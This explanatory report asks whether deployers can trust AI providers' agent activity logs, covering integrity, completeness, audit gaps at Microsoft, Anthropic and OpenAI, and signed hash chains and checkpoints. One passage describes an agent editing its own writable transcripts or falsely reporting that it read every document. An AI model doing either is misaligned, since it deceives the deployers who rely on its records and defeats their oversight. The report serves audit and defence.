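# Can deployers trust the activity logs that AI providers keep of their own agents?

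## How an agent's activity log is made and what it could guarantee

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions to complete a task, such as opening a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Providers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI supply agents to other organisations, called deployers, which use them for correspondence, programming or customer service. The deployer is responsible for the results, but its staff seldom watch an agent work. Afterwards they have an activity log, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's prompts, replies, tool calls, results and approvals. The provider's software usually writes this log.

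*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for such logs, which were meant to help investigators trace a harm back through the agent's actions to its source. The paper proposed collecting logs both from the company that runs the agent (which it confusingly calls the "deployer") and from the companies whose tools and services the agent calls. The company that runs the agent can see everything that enters and leaves it, while a flight-booking site, for example, sees only the booking.

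### One task from request to effect

An employee at a law firm might ask an agent to read a folder of case documents, summarise them and email the summary to an outside lawyer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a similar case with invented records.

The employee types the request into an application, and the firm can store the request there if it owns the application. The harness, which is the software that drives the model, then adds standing instructions and a list of tools to the request and sends everything to the model. The model only returns text, so it cannot open a folder itself. When that text includes a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to run it with), the harness performs the call and sends the result back to the model. Whoever runs the harness and the company that serves the model can each keep a copy of this exchange.

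The harness now fetches the documents. If they sit on the firm's own file server, the server can log which account opened which file. The harness puts their contents into the next prompt, and the model returns a summary and another tool call, this one for an email, with a recipient, a message and an attachment. Some harnesses pause here for approval. The harness may show the employee a button and log the click, or a separate authorisation server, which issues permissions, may record that a signed-in person approved this recipient and this attachment. Zhao and colleagues consider the authorisation server's record much stronger evidence, because a click logged by the agent's own interface shows only that the interface registered an event under somebody's account. The firm's mail gateway then delivers the message. It can log the time, the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, and the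 outside lawyer's mail system can log the arrival.

Half a dozen systems could therefore record something, but only the harness handles the whole task. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all sixteen agent frameworks it audited. The paper also identifies two places where another program could write one. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so a program placed at those two points can keep an independent record, meaning one that the log's writer does not control.

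Records from outside systems tend to be narrow. The gateway's entry shows that an email went out, but not the instructions behind it. If the agent and a person share an account, the entry may not even show which of them sent the email.

### Who runs the harness

Who controls these recording points depends on where the harness runs and whose product it is. Anthropic sells all three of the usual arrangements, and *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Anthropic, 2026) presents them as successive stages of the company's products.

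The deployer can run a harness of its own. With Anthropic's basic programming interface, the customer sends a prompt and receives a reply, and the customer's own code runs the tools, feeds the results back and writes the log. Anthropic's servers handle every model call, so each side can hold a record that the other cannot alter. However, Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* explains that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building such agents, sends its traces to OpenAI by default. The customer can add a destination or replace OpenAI's.

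The harness can also run on the deployer's machines while remaining the provider's product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way, and so do agents that customers build on its Agent SDK. According to Anthropic's documentation, the SDK starts the Claude Code program in the background, and that program records the activity. The deployer owns the computer and can therefore watch processes, files and network traffic from outside the harness. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes the same arrangement for sessions that staff start from a browser or a phone.

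Finally, the provider can host everything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such service, with a harness, a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment where the agent's code runs) and a session log. The harness writes events to the log as it runs. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The customer can fetch the full event history, as Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains, but Anthropic's servers hold the original.

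According to a guide from Daytona, which supplies sandboxes, a customer can host only the sandbox. Commands then run on the customer's infrastructure, while the agent loop and the session history stay with Anthropic. Anthropic now also offers a version that the customer hosts in full.

| Record | Deployer runs its own harness | Provider's harness, deployer's machines | Provider hosts everything |
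|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Deployer's code writes it | Provider's code writes it, on a machine the deployer controls | Provider writes and stores it |
| Copy of each model call | Model's supplier, if it keeps one | Model's supplier, if it keeps one | Usually the same provider |
| Commands and file changes | Deployer can observe them | Deployer can observe them | Provider only, unless the deployer hosts the sandbox |
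| Email delivery | Deployer's mail gateway | Deployer's mail gateway | Deployer's mail gateway, if the agent's mail passes through it |

An agent's log is hardest to check under full hosting, because the company that supplies the model also writes the log. A model supplier's copy of each call can be used to check a log that the deployer wrote, but it is a much weaker check on a log that the supplier wrote itself. The deployer can still compare the log with records from its own file server and mail gateway, but a web search or a script that ran inside the provider's sandbox may leave no trace on the deployer's systems.

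Most deployers also cannot read the harness's code to find out what it would record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that 23 were fully closed source. Of the 30, ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. The survey relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so it may understate what paying customers get.

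### What a deployer might want the log to guarantee

A log can lack integrity, completeness or accuracy, and each is a separate failure. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the harness wrote them. If the log shows an email to the outside lawyer at 10:02 and an administrator later swaps in another address, the log has lost its integrity. Completeness means that the log contains every action it should. In one of the cases that Zhao and colleagues invented, the mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has entries for only three. Accuracy means that an entry describes what happened. An entry reading "12 files read" is inaccurate if the harness hit an error on the last file and counted it anyway.

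"Every action it should contain" assumes a rule about what belongs in the log. Zhao and colleagues therefore want any claim about an agent to specify, before anyone checks it, four things that "every action is logged" leaves open: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

A hosted agent's log may list events correctly and still differ from the text the model had when it produced a given tool call. Anthropic's harness can transform logged events before passing them to the model, for instance to organise a long history.

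These properties matter only if the log exists and someone can access it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows how much retention varies within one company. Anthropic keeps transcripts of hosted agent sessions until the customer deletes them, while self-hosting customers store their own. The Activity Feed, one of Anthropic's records for compliance work, goes back six years. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models. For products covered by a zero-data-retention agreement, it stores no prompts or replies after returning the answer, unless the law or a safety flag requires it. Claude Code keeps a plain-text transcript on the user's own machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic, so a firm whose client complains after that may have nothing to examine.

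Chan and colleagues anticipated this conflict. Some harms emerge slowly, which is a reason to keep logs for a long time, but business customers want assurances that the provider keeps nothing, and data-protection law may treat an agent's log as personal data.

A deployer can reduce the problem by keeping its own copy of the log. Many products can export telemetry, which is the same data as the log, sent as the agent produces it. For example, Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* explains how large customers can route the full audit data to their own server and set their own retention period. This copy protects the deployer against later edits and early deletion. However, it contains only what the provider's software emitted, so it is not an independent record, and an action that never produced an entry is missing from both the log and the copy.

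### Fingerprints, signatures, chains and checkpoints

Cryptography offers several tools for protecting a log's integrity. The basic one is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash, of fixed length (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). Changing one comma in a document gives a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two documents with the same hash.

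To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and a valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact data. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can confirm where a request came from. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found no other that did this.

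In a hash chain, each entry carries the fingerprint of the one before. Write *e*ₙ for the *n*th entry and *H* for the hash function, and the chain is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

An edit to entry 40 changes *h*₄₀, which changes *h*₄₁, and so on to the end, so a reader who recomputes the chain will find the break. But the provider, which writes the log, can also recompute the chain and hand over a new one that fits the edited entries. A checkpoint guards against this if someone outside the provider holds a copy. It consists of a fingerprint of the whole log and a count of its entries at one moment, for instance *h*₅₀₀ and 500. If the deployer received that checkpoint at noon, the provider cannot later present a different version of the first 500 entries without a mismatch.

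Ordinary monitoring products mostly lack these tools. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a framework for judging what an agent's records can support, compares a range of systems and finds that observability tools, the dashboards engineers use to watch running software, do not address protecting evidence at all. Signatures, chains and checkpoints also apply only to entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues prove that they cannot show that a log is complete.

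### Four causes of a wrong log

A log can be wrong because of a bug rather than dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found a case in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model returned several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but the record it saved omitted both the reply and the rejection. Every entry in that record was true, and nothing in it showed that anything was missing.

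Other gaps come from a product decision not to record something. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several. Detailed tracing is off by default, and when a customer turns it on, the traces still omit the text of prompts and the content of tool calls until the customer changes further settings. Even then, the traces don't record the output of a tool call that ends in an error. Some of these omissions have sensible reasons, chiefly privacy. The line between a deliberate omission and a bug is unclear, and Dai and colleagues make no claim about what any framework's developers intended.

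Someone at the provider could also falsify the log, either by editing entries after the fact or by building the harness to write false ones. A hash chain with an outside checkpoint can expose a later edit, but not an entry that was false from the start. Management need not be involved, since an engineer who wants to hide an outage could do either without anyone's approval.

The agent itself could also make the log misleading, in at least two ways. It may be able to alter the log directly if it can write to the place where the log is stored. This seems possible in principle with Claude Code, whose local transcripts are plain text on a machine where the agent can run commands, unless permissions prevent it. Anthropic's hosted service keeps the session log outside the sandbox, which makes direct tampering harder. The agent can also make a false statement about its work, which is simpler and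 requires no access to the log. If it skipped half the folder but ends with "I have read all the documents", the harness will accurately record that false statement.

Each cause calls for a different response. Testing can find bugs, and a customer can negotiate over product decisions or change the settings. Exposing falsification requires an independent record. But a deployer may see the same orderly-looking log in all four cases.

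### What the provider stands to gain and lose

Providers have reasons to keep honest logs. They may have promised them in a contract. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities without visibility into what the agents do, so a provider that wants this business has a motive to supply that visibility. Article 12 of the EU AI Act adds some legal pressure by requiring high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. Anthropic's hosted agents also recover from a crash by rereading the session log, so a log with many events missing would break the product. This engineering incentive probably does not extend to entries that matter only to an investigator, such as who approved an email.

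Concerns about liability and reputation can discourage providers from keeping or sharing detailed logs. A log that helps a customer repair a mistake can also support that customer's claim for damages, and it can embarrass the provider if it shows the agent working around a restriction. Detailed logging also costs money, as Chan and colleagues note. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of their 30 agents, and they suspect developers of disclosing selectively. This is only loose evidence about the logs companies give to customers, because it concerns what they tell the public.

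A provider can yield to these pressures without forging anything. It can leave a category of events out of the log, or delete those records after 30 days, and neither breaches the contract if the contract never mentioned those events.

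## Gaps in the agent logs that Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI supply

Employees can ask Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, to find and summarise company documents, and their employer gets an audit log of what it did. According to Microsoft's documentation, this logging is automatic once a customer has switched auditing on. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could read and summarise a file without this appearing in the log.

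### Files that Copilot read without a record

Korman found the fault by accident while testing a Pistachio feature that depended on the audit log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should record that Copilot opened it on the user's behalf. With a small change to the request, the user still got the summary, but the log did not record that Copilot had opened the file. This worked on any file, so an employee could have used it deliberately when taking documents to a competitor. Because Korman had found the fault by chance, he concluded that other people had probably triggered it without noticing, and that the log of any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 was probably incomplete. That inference seems fair, but he had no way to count the missing records.

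*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), by independent specialists in Microsoft's products at Office 365 for IT Pros, describes the fault slightly differently, as data missing from the events that record Copilot's use of files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store. If so, the log might still have had an entry for the conversation, but without the file. Either way, a company searching the log for everyone who had opened a particular contract would have missed the access through Copilot.

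Korman found the fault on 4 July and reported it immediately. On 7 July the Microsoft Security Response Center marked the case as one it was trying to reproduce. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although nobody had told Korman about a fix. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

He then asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and is one of the main ways customers hear about such flaws. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers need to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman objected that this was not the company's published policy. Microsoft then told him that it would not issue a number because it had rated the fault "important" rather than "critical".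 Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy, though he disagrees with the policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to disclose the problem.

Microsoft's first reason works for most flaws in online software, because customers have nothing to install once the company has repaired its servers. It works badly for a log, because the repair doesn't restore the missing entries. A hospital that used the log in June to find out who opened a patient's file could still have the wrong answer, and would need to know that to look for other evidence. Korman makes a similar point about companies that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health records.

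Microsoft had also been warned earlier. After publishing, Korman learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and publicly disclosed the same problem about a year before, so the gap seems to have stayed open for roughly that long.

### Missing administrative events and lost security logs

A second gap involved Copilot Studio, the Microsoft tool that customers use to build their own agents. The missing entries covered changes people made to an agent's settings, which an investigator may need as much as entries about the agent's own actions.

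Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found it. In August 2025 they created a test agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for any slow entries to arrive and then compared the log with Microsoft's own list of the events it records. Four kinds of event were missing:

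- changes to how the agent checks who its users are
- changes to the settings that record its conversations
- sharing the agent with other staff
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users, turned off the recording of its conversations and published it without any of these steps appearing in the customer's log. The anonymous conversations would also have been missing, because Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for signed-in users.

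Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks, rated it "important" and was logging all four events by early October. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied in November that it was working as intended, and changed the documentation to match.

On 13 November, Datadog found that two of the four events were again failing to appear, or appeared only sometimes, despite the earlier repair. These two events, changes to user checks and changes to conversation recording, were the most useful to an investigator. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, but on 2 March it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog still listed both events as unreliable when it published on 10 March.

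Microsoft had lost a much larger amount of log data in September 2024, and that time it told its customers. Business Insider's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (2024) reported on 4 October that a bug had made log collection inconsistent between 2 and 19 September. The bug was in Microsoft's internal "monitoring agents", which are ordinary log-gathering programs, not AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra, Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud among the affected products. Customers use Purview to search the audit log that holds Copilot's entries, but none of the reports establishes that any Copilot entries were lost.

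ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Customer Security Logs Misplaced Due to Vulnerability*, which relays reporting by BleepingComputer, lists more services and dates some of the disruption to early October. It also traces the bug to Microsoft's work on a different fault in the log-collection service. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice-president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had reversed the change that caused the problem and contacted every affected customer.

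Microsoft's notice told those customers which weeks of logs to distrust, but Copilot customers got no such notice in 2025. The reasons Microsoft gave Korman don't explain why a gap in an audit log should matter less than a gap in a security log. Microsoft may have treated the 2024 loss differently because it was bigger and affected products built to detect attacks. A deployer that wants to hear about both kinds of gap would be wise to require notice in its contract.

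### Cowork's seven months outside Anthropic's audit records

The main gap in Anthropic's logs was a product decision, which the company announced. Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that can read and edit files, use other applications and run scheduled tasks. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it was released as a preview on 12 January 2026 and became generally available on 9 April.

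A copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from 27 March 2026 states that the audit logs, data exports and Compliance API did not cover Cowork. Large customers use the Compliance API to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Cowork's conversation history stayed on each employee's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork "for regulated workloads", but it was on by default for business customers until an owner switched it off.

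Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a security review for the university's staff, identifies as the most critical concern about the product that the university would have had no central way to see what people used Cowork for, which files it opened or what it did with them.

Customers did have a telemetry stream in OpenTelemetry, an open standard that most monitoring products accept. Anthropic announced in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* that the stream now included tool calls, files read or modified, and whether a person or an automatic rule had approved each action. These records cover much of what an investigator would want, but Anthropic had warned in March that the stream did not replace audit logging for compliance.

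According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the audit coverage began on 3 August for Cowork sessions in the cloud and on 11 August for Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines, and both left beta on 26 August. Anthropic wrote in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that this "closes a gap", but sessions that ended before capture began for an organisation do not appear in the list.

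Anthropic's audit-log export still seems to leave out Cowork activity, one of the three original exclusions. As Anthropic described it in early September 2026, the export covers the previous 180 days and lists events such as sign-ins, invitations and file uploads, but has no event type for anything Cowork does. *Securing Claude Cowork*, published by Harmonic Security, which sells security tools for AI use, reaches the same conclusion.

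### What Anthropic records now

Customers can now use several Anthropic records, which differ in content and source. The table describes them as of October and November 2026.

| Record | Contents | Kept for | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity Feed | Who did what and when, without the text of prompts or replies | 6 years | Anthropic |
| Transcripts of sessions on users' machines | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | 6 years by default; 30 days for customers with the health-records configuration | Anthropic's servers, from the requests that reach them |
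| Transcripts of cloud sessions | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | No default period | Anthropic |
| OpenTelemetry stream from Cowork | Tool calls, approvals, errors and costs; text only if the customer turns it on | As long as the customer likes | Anthropic's software, by default on the user's device |

Anthropic's Activity Feed has the broadest stated coverage. *Query the Activity Feed* states that it records "every authentication, chat, file, project, administrative, and platform action" in the customer's organisation. But recording starts only when the customer enables the Compliance API. The *Compliance API FAQ* explains that Anthropic records almost no activity while the API is off and cannot recover the missing records later. Unlike Copilot Studio, which failed to log a very similar event, Anthropic does record when someone switches the API off, so a later reader can see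 when the gap began and who caused it.

The transcripts are closer to what this report calls an activity log. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic's servers assemble them from the requests that the Claude program sends to the model, with nothing extra installed on the computer. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that such a transcript covers only what passed between the user's program and Claude, "not what occurred on the device".

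If an agent on a lawyer's laptop runs a script that tidies a folder, the transcript will contain the command and whatever text the script printed and the program sent back. If the script also deleted a file and printed nothing about it, the deletion may not appear anywhere. The servers can check the model's replies, which they produced, but not the tool results the program sends, because the tools ran somewhere else. When a program sends an earlier reply that Anthropic cannot match to one it captured, the transcript marks the reply's authorship as unverified.

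Anthropic names a number of exclusions. As of 13 November 2026, the transcripts leave out:

- Claude Code sessions in the cloud
- Claude Code sessions that use a developer's key or run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms
- sessions on users' machines under a zero-data-retention agreement
- the model's private reasoning, the definitions of its tools, and images
- the standing instructions given to the model in sessions on users' machines, which a marker replaces

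Tool inputs and results are cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more. Customers on the cheaper Team plan can use Cowork but not the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the API gives developers who build on the Claude Platform administrative events but no prompts or replies, so they have to log those themselves.

These exclusions matter most when employees can choose how to access the agent. Claude Code sessions leave a transcript when a programmer signs in with a company account, but not when the same programmer uses a developer's key. A compliance officer who sees only the recorded sessions could easily mistake them for all of that person's work.

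Some of the records that do appear are ambiguous. Anthropic labels a message "not_captured" both when it has no content to return and when it has the content but withholds it under its own data-handling policies. When a customer requests a session on a user's machine, the reply "not found" can mean that the session never existed, has expired, falls under a zero-retention agreement, or belongs to an organisation the customer's key cannot read.

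Cloud sessions have a different weakness because users can delete them. The Compliance API still lists a deleted ordinary chat, with the time of deletion but not the content, whereas a deleted cloud Cowork session disappears from the list. An employee with something to hide could therefore remove the transcript before anyone asked for it, unless the employer had already exported a copy. Harmonic Security reports that Cowork has run in the cloud by default since July 2026, so cloud sessions are no longer unusual.

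The telemetry stream only partly makes up for this. Claude Cowork sends nothing to the customer's server until an administrator supplies an address, and by default current versions then send metadata without the text of prompts, replies or tool inputs. The customer can turn on the text for sessions that start in the desktop application. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* confirms that only metadata is available for sessions that start on the web or a phone and for scheduled tasks in the cloud. The stream therefore gives the least detail about agents that work entirely on Anthropic's machines, for which the deployer also has the fewest records of its own.

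The stream is still useful alongside the transcripts. For sessions on a user's computer, the stream normally comes from the device and the transcript from Anthropic's servers, so a bug in one need not affect the other. Customers can match the two using the user and organisation identifiers they share. However, Anthropic's software produces both, so neither is an independent record. Anthropic numbers the events within a session, which might help a customer notice a missing one, but the numbering restarts whenever a paused session resumes.

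None of this comes with a signature or an outside check on completeness. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that the company's lists carry no total count and no checksum (a short code for detecting errors in data). It advises customers who want to show that an export is complete to note where it started and ended and how many records they collected, and to store a fingerprint of each record. These steps can prove that a customer downloaded every record Anthropic made available and has not altered them since, but not that those records cover everything that happened. The fingerprints also don't commit Anthropic to anything, because the customer makes them.

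Anthropic's "inference hooks", which it has been testing since 5 August 2026, might help a little. They send each prompt they cover to a server run by the customer and wait for permission before the model answers. The feature is meant for blocking dangerous prompts, but a customer that logged every prompt it received could compare its own list with the transcripts. Anthropic's systems decide what to send, so the list would have the same weakness as any other copy, but the customer would at least have recorded each prompt before the model did anything.

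### OpenAI's "immutable" log files

OpenAI makes a stronger-sounding promise. On 11 December 2025, it announced the Compliance Logs Platform in an update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The platform lets business customers download "immutable, time-windowed" log files, each covering a set period, and the data arrives within minutes.

OpenAI's log files cover a good deal of agent activity. Elastic, whose software can import them, says they record logins, administrative changes, and requests to connected applications, along with the applications' responses. For Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, they record prompts, responses and tool calls. Agents that customers build in their own workspaces have a separate log. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says the logs also include messages from chats that an employee has locked with a PIN, so locking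 a chat does not hide it from the employer's compliance staff.

In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says it requires its staff to log in through ChatGPT, which makes their Codex activity available in the Compliance Logs Platform. This implies that work done through another kind of login may be missing, so a deployer should probably impose the same rule before relying on the logs.

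The files are also available for a much shorter time than Anthropic's transcripts. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a data-transfer product, notes that the product can fetch only the last 30 days of most of these logs because of a limit on OpenAI's side. Customers have the older logs only if they already downloaded a copy.

OpenAI writes the log files and stores the originals, so "immutable" means that OpenAI promises not to alter them. An immutable file can still be incomplete. For example, the file for 10:00 to 11:00 could be missing an action taken at 10:30 because it was never recorded. OpenAI does not appear to offer a signature on the files or any check by an outside party.

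Because OpenAI divides the logs into fixed periods, customers do have a simple way to test the promise. A customer can download a file on the day it appears, store its fingerprint, then download the file again three weeks later and compare fingerprints. If they differ, the file has changed. The stored fingerprint works much like the checkpoint described earlier, and the test needs no cooperation from OpenAI beyond a second download.

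OpenAI promises less to developers who build their own products on its models. Their administrative audit log produces data only after the customer enables it. In *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, OpenAI says it keeps these logs on a "best-effort basis", with no fixed retention period and no guarantee that they will remain available. The word "immutable" therefore applies only to the logs of one OpenAI product.

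### How each gap came to light

A log does not mark where an entry is missing, so one that shows forty actions looks the same whether the agent took forty or forty-one. Odd patterns are also a poor guide to gaps. Anthropic warns customers not to judge a log's completeness by the volume of activity. For example, the log may show nobody viewing a chat during a period when staff exchanged messages with Claude. This can be normal, because viewing entries depend on how each application loads its pages.

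People learned of every gap described here from a source other than the log. Korman had a summary of the file on his screen but found no record of the file in the log. Datadog's researchers had a list of the changes they had just made. Microsoft told customers in 2024 that its collection software had failed, and customers could read about the Cowork exclusion on Anthropic's support page.

Microsoft supplies both Copilot and the document store it reads from. When Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft deliberately records a Copilot event instead of the ordinary file-access event. Korman thinks this is the right design, since the user has not opened the file directly. But when the Copilot record failed, there was no ordinary event as a backup, so a deployer could not have caught the unrecorded access by checking the document store's own records, as they would normally hope to do.

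A deployer can copy the researchers' method. Its staff can carry out a set of known actions with the agent, wait a day and check that each one has an entry. This takes little effort, and the provider need not agree to it or know about it. The test needs many actions of different kinds, because Copilot missed ordinary requests only occasionally, and a short test that used nothing else could easily have passed. It also needs repeating, since Copilot Studio passed in October 2025 and failed in November. The test would not reveal an entry that someone at the provider removed after the staff had checked it. A copy or fingerprint of the entries, held by the deployer, would help detect that.

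## What a signed log proves: Amazon's CloudTrail and the public log of web certificates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to sign the agent logs it gives its customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, does sign a comparable log. Its CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's account, such as an employee starting a server or changing a colleague's permissions. AWS both runs the services it logs and writes the log, much like an AI provider hosting an agent.

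### How CloudTrail signs its log files

CloudTrail delivers log files to the customer's own storage area on Amazon's servers. To have them signed, the customer turns on a feature called log file integrity validation. It works in four steps, which AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes:

1. CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour it writes a digest file, which lists the log files from the past hour and the fingerprint of each.
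3. It adds the fingerprint and signature of the previous digest, so the digests form a hash chain.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key and delivers it to the same storage area, in a separate folder.

The sample digest in AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* covers 14:01 to 15:01 on 17 August 2015 and lists one log file. CloudTrail also delivers a digest with an empty list for an hour with no activity, so a quiet hour looks different from an hour whose log files someone deleted.

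### What the customer's check reports

The customer checks the files with an AWS command. The command starts with the newest digest in the chosen period and confirms that this file is still where CloudTrail put it. It then checks the digest's signature against a public key from AWS, recomputes the fingerprint of each log file the digest lists, and moves back to the previous digest. It can report that a log file is valid, has changed since delivery, is missing or has an unreadable format.

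If a digest is missing or its signature fails, the command cannot check that hour's log files. In one of AWS's examples, the summary reports 22 of 23 digests valid and 63 of 63 log files valid. The detailed output lists no log files for the hour whose digest failed, so the 63 files come only from the other hours, and a customer who read only the last line of the summary would not notice the gap. The command also ignores any file that no digest lists, so it gives no warning if somebody adds a forged log file to the folder.

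Some gaps have innocent causes. A mistake in the storage permissions can stop AWS from delivering digests, and the chain may look broken until AWS redelivers them. If a customer turns validation off on 2 January and on again on 10 January, no digests cover the days between, and the new chain has no link to the old one. An intruder with enough permissions could presumably do the same, though the gap would be visible afterwards.

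AWS claims only that the check shows whether a log file was "modified, deleted, or unchanged after CloudTrail delivered it". It doesn't detect anything that went wrong before delivery. By default, CloudTrail does not log what AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* calls data events. These include reading and deleting stored files, according to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* If an agent deleted a client's documents from Amazon's storage, a customer with the default settings could have a log that passes every check but has no record of the deletion.

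AWS holds the private key and also supplies the public one, so the feature mainly protects the log against other people who can reach the storage, such as an intruder or the customer's own administrators. To guard against changes by AWS, a customer can copy each digest to a computer outside Amazon as it arrives. The customer can later check the log against these copies, and their signatures would make it hard for AWS to deny having issued them. AWS's validation command does not work on files that the customer has moved, but AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how to build a tool that does.

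An AI provider could offer the same service with one small signed file an hour. CloudTrail is also already useful to some deployers, because when another company's agent works inside their AWS account, Amazon's log is an independent record of what the agent did there.

### Six things that can go wrong with a four-entry log

Suppose that a law firm's agent has produced this log:

1. 10:00, opened the case folder
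2. 10:01, read 12 files
3. 10:02, emailed the summary to the outside lawyer
4. 10:05, deleted the draft summary

The table compares three protections. In the first, the provider signs each entry separately. In the second, it links the entries in a hash chain and signs the newest fingerprint after every entry. In the third, the deployer also receives a checkpoint at 10:06, containing the fingerprint *h*₄ and the number 4. An "intruder" is anyone who can change the stored log but does not have the provider's key.

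| What happens | Separate signatures | Signed hash chain | Checkpoint held by the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the address in entry 3 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder deletes entry 2 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder cuts off entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The provider changes entry 3, then recomputes and re-signs everything | Missed | Missed | Caught |
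| The agent emails a second person, and the harness never records it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness writes "read 12 files" after reading 11, and the provider signs the entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal the deletion, because the three remaining entries are still genuine. The chain does reveal it, because the fingerprint at entry 3 depends on the one at entry 2. Deleting the last entry is harder to detect, because the first three entries still form a valid chain and the intruder can present the signature that the provider made at 10:02. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes this weakness in the audit log of its own software, which screens AI-designed plans for editing genomes, and proposes that someone keep the newest fingerprint and the entry count elsewhere. CloudTrail's hourly schedule also helps, because a customer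 who finds no digest for the latest hour knows that one should exist.

Without signatures, even an intruder could change a record and recompute the chain. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that runs inside an agent and chains its records without signing them. Nobody needs a key to check the chain, or to rebuild it after deleting a record. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, wants an outside witness to store the number of records and the latest fingerprint at regular intervals, and plans to fund the project by selling that service. Zorz points out that a witness run by the provider proves nothing to the customer.

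*Auditable Agents* grades how well a log is protected on a four-step scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys protect their records with cryptography or make tampering evident. The scale is a reasonable guide to how well a log resists intruders. It is less helpful to a deployer who distrusts the provider, because the top grade does not require anyone outside the provider to hold a checkpoint.

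A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the provider issues one at 10:06, it can still freely rewrite an entry from 10:07 until it issues the next. Schneier and Kelsey's method for keeping logs on untrusted machines likewise protects only the entries made before an attacker takes over the machine.

Frequent checkpoints are cheap, however. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that groups an agent's events into batches and publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain. With batches of 100 events, publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, and recording added about 48 microseconds to a typical event. These figures suggest that expense is not a good reason for a provider to withhold checkpoints. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, the full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to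 present two versions of the log, with no false alarms. Those detection rates mainly confirm that the code works, since the mathematics already implies them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness, so their work does not address the last two rows of the table. No protection applied after the harness has written its entries can help with either. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications. A signature has one use in the last row, because it ties the provider to the false entry. If the firm's file server contradicts the log by showing that the agent read 11 files, the provider cannot easily claim that the firm altered the log.

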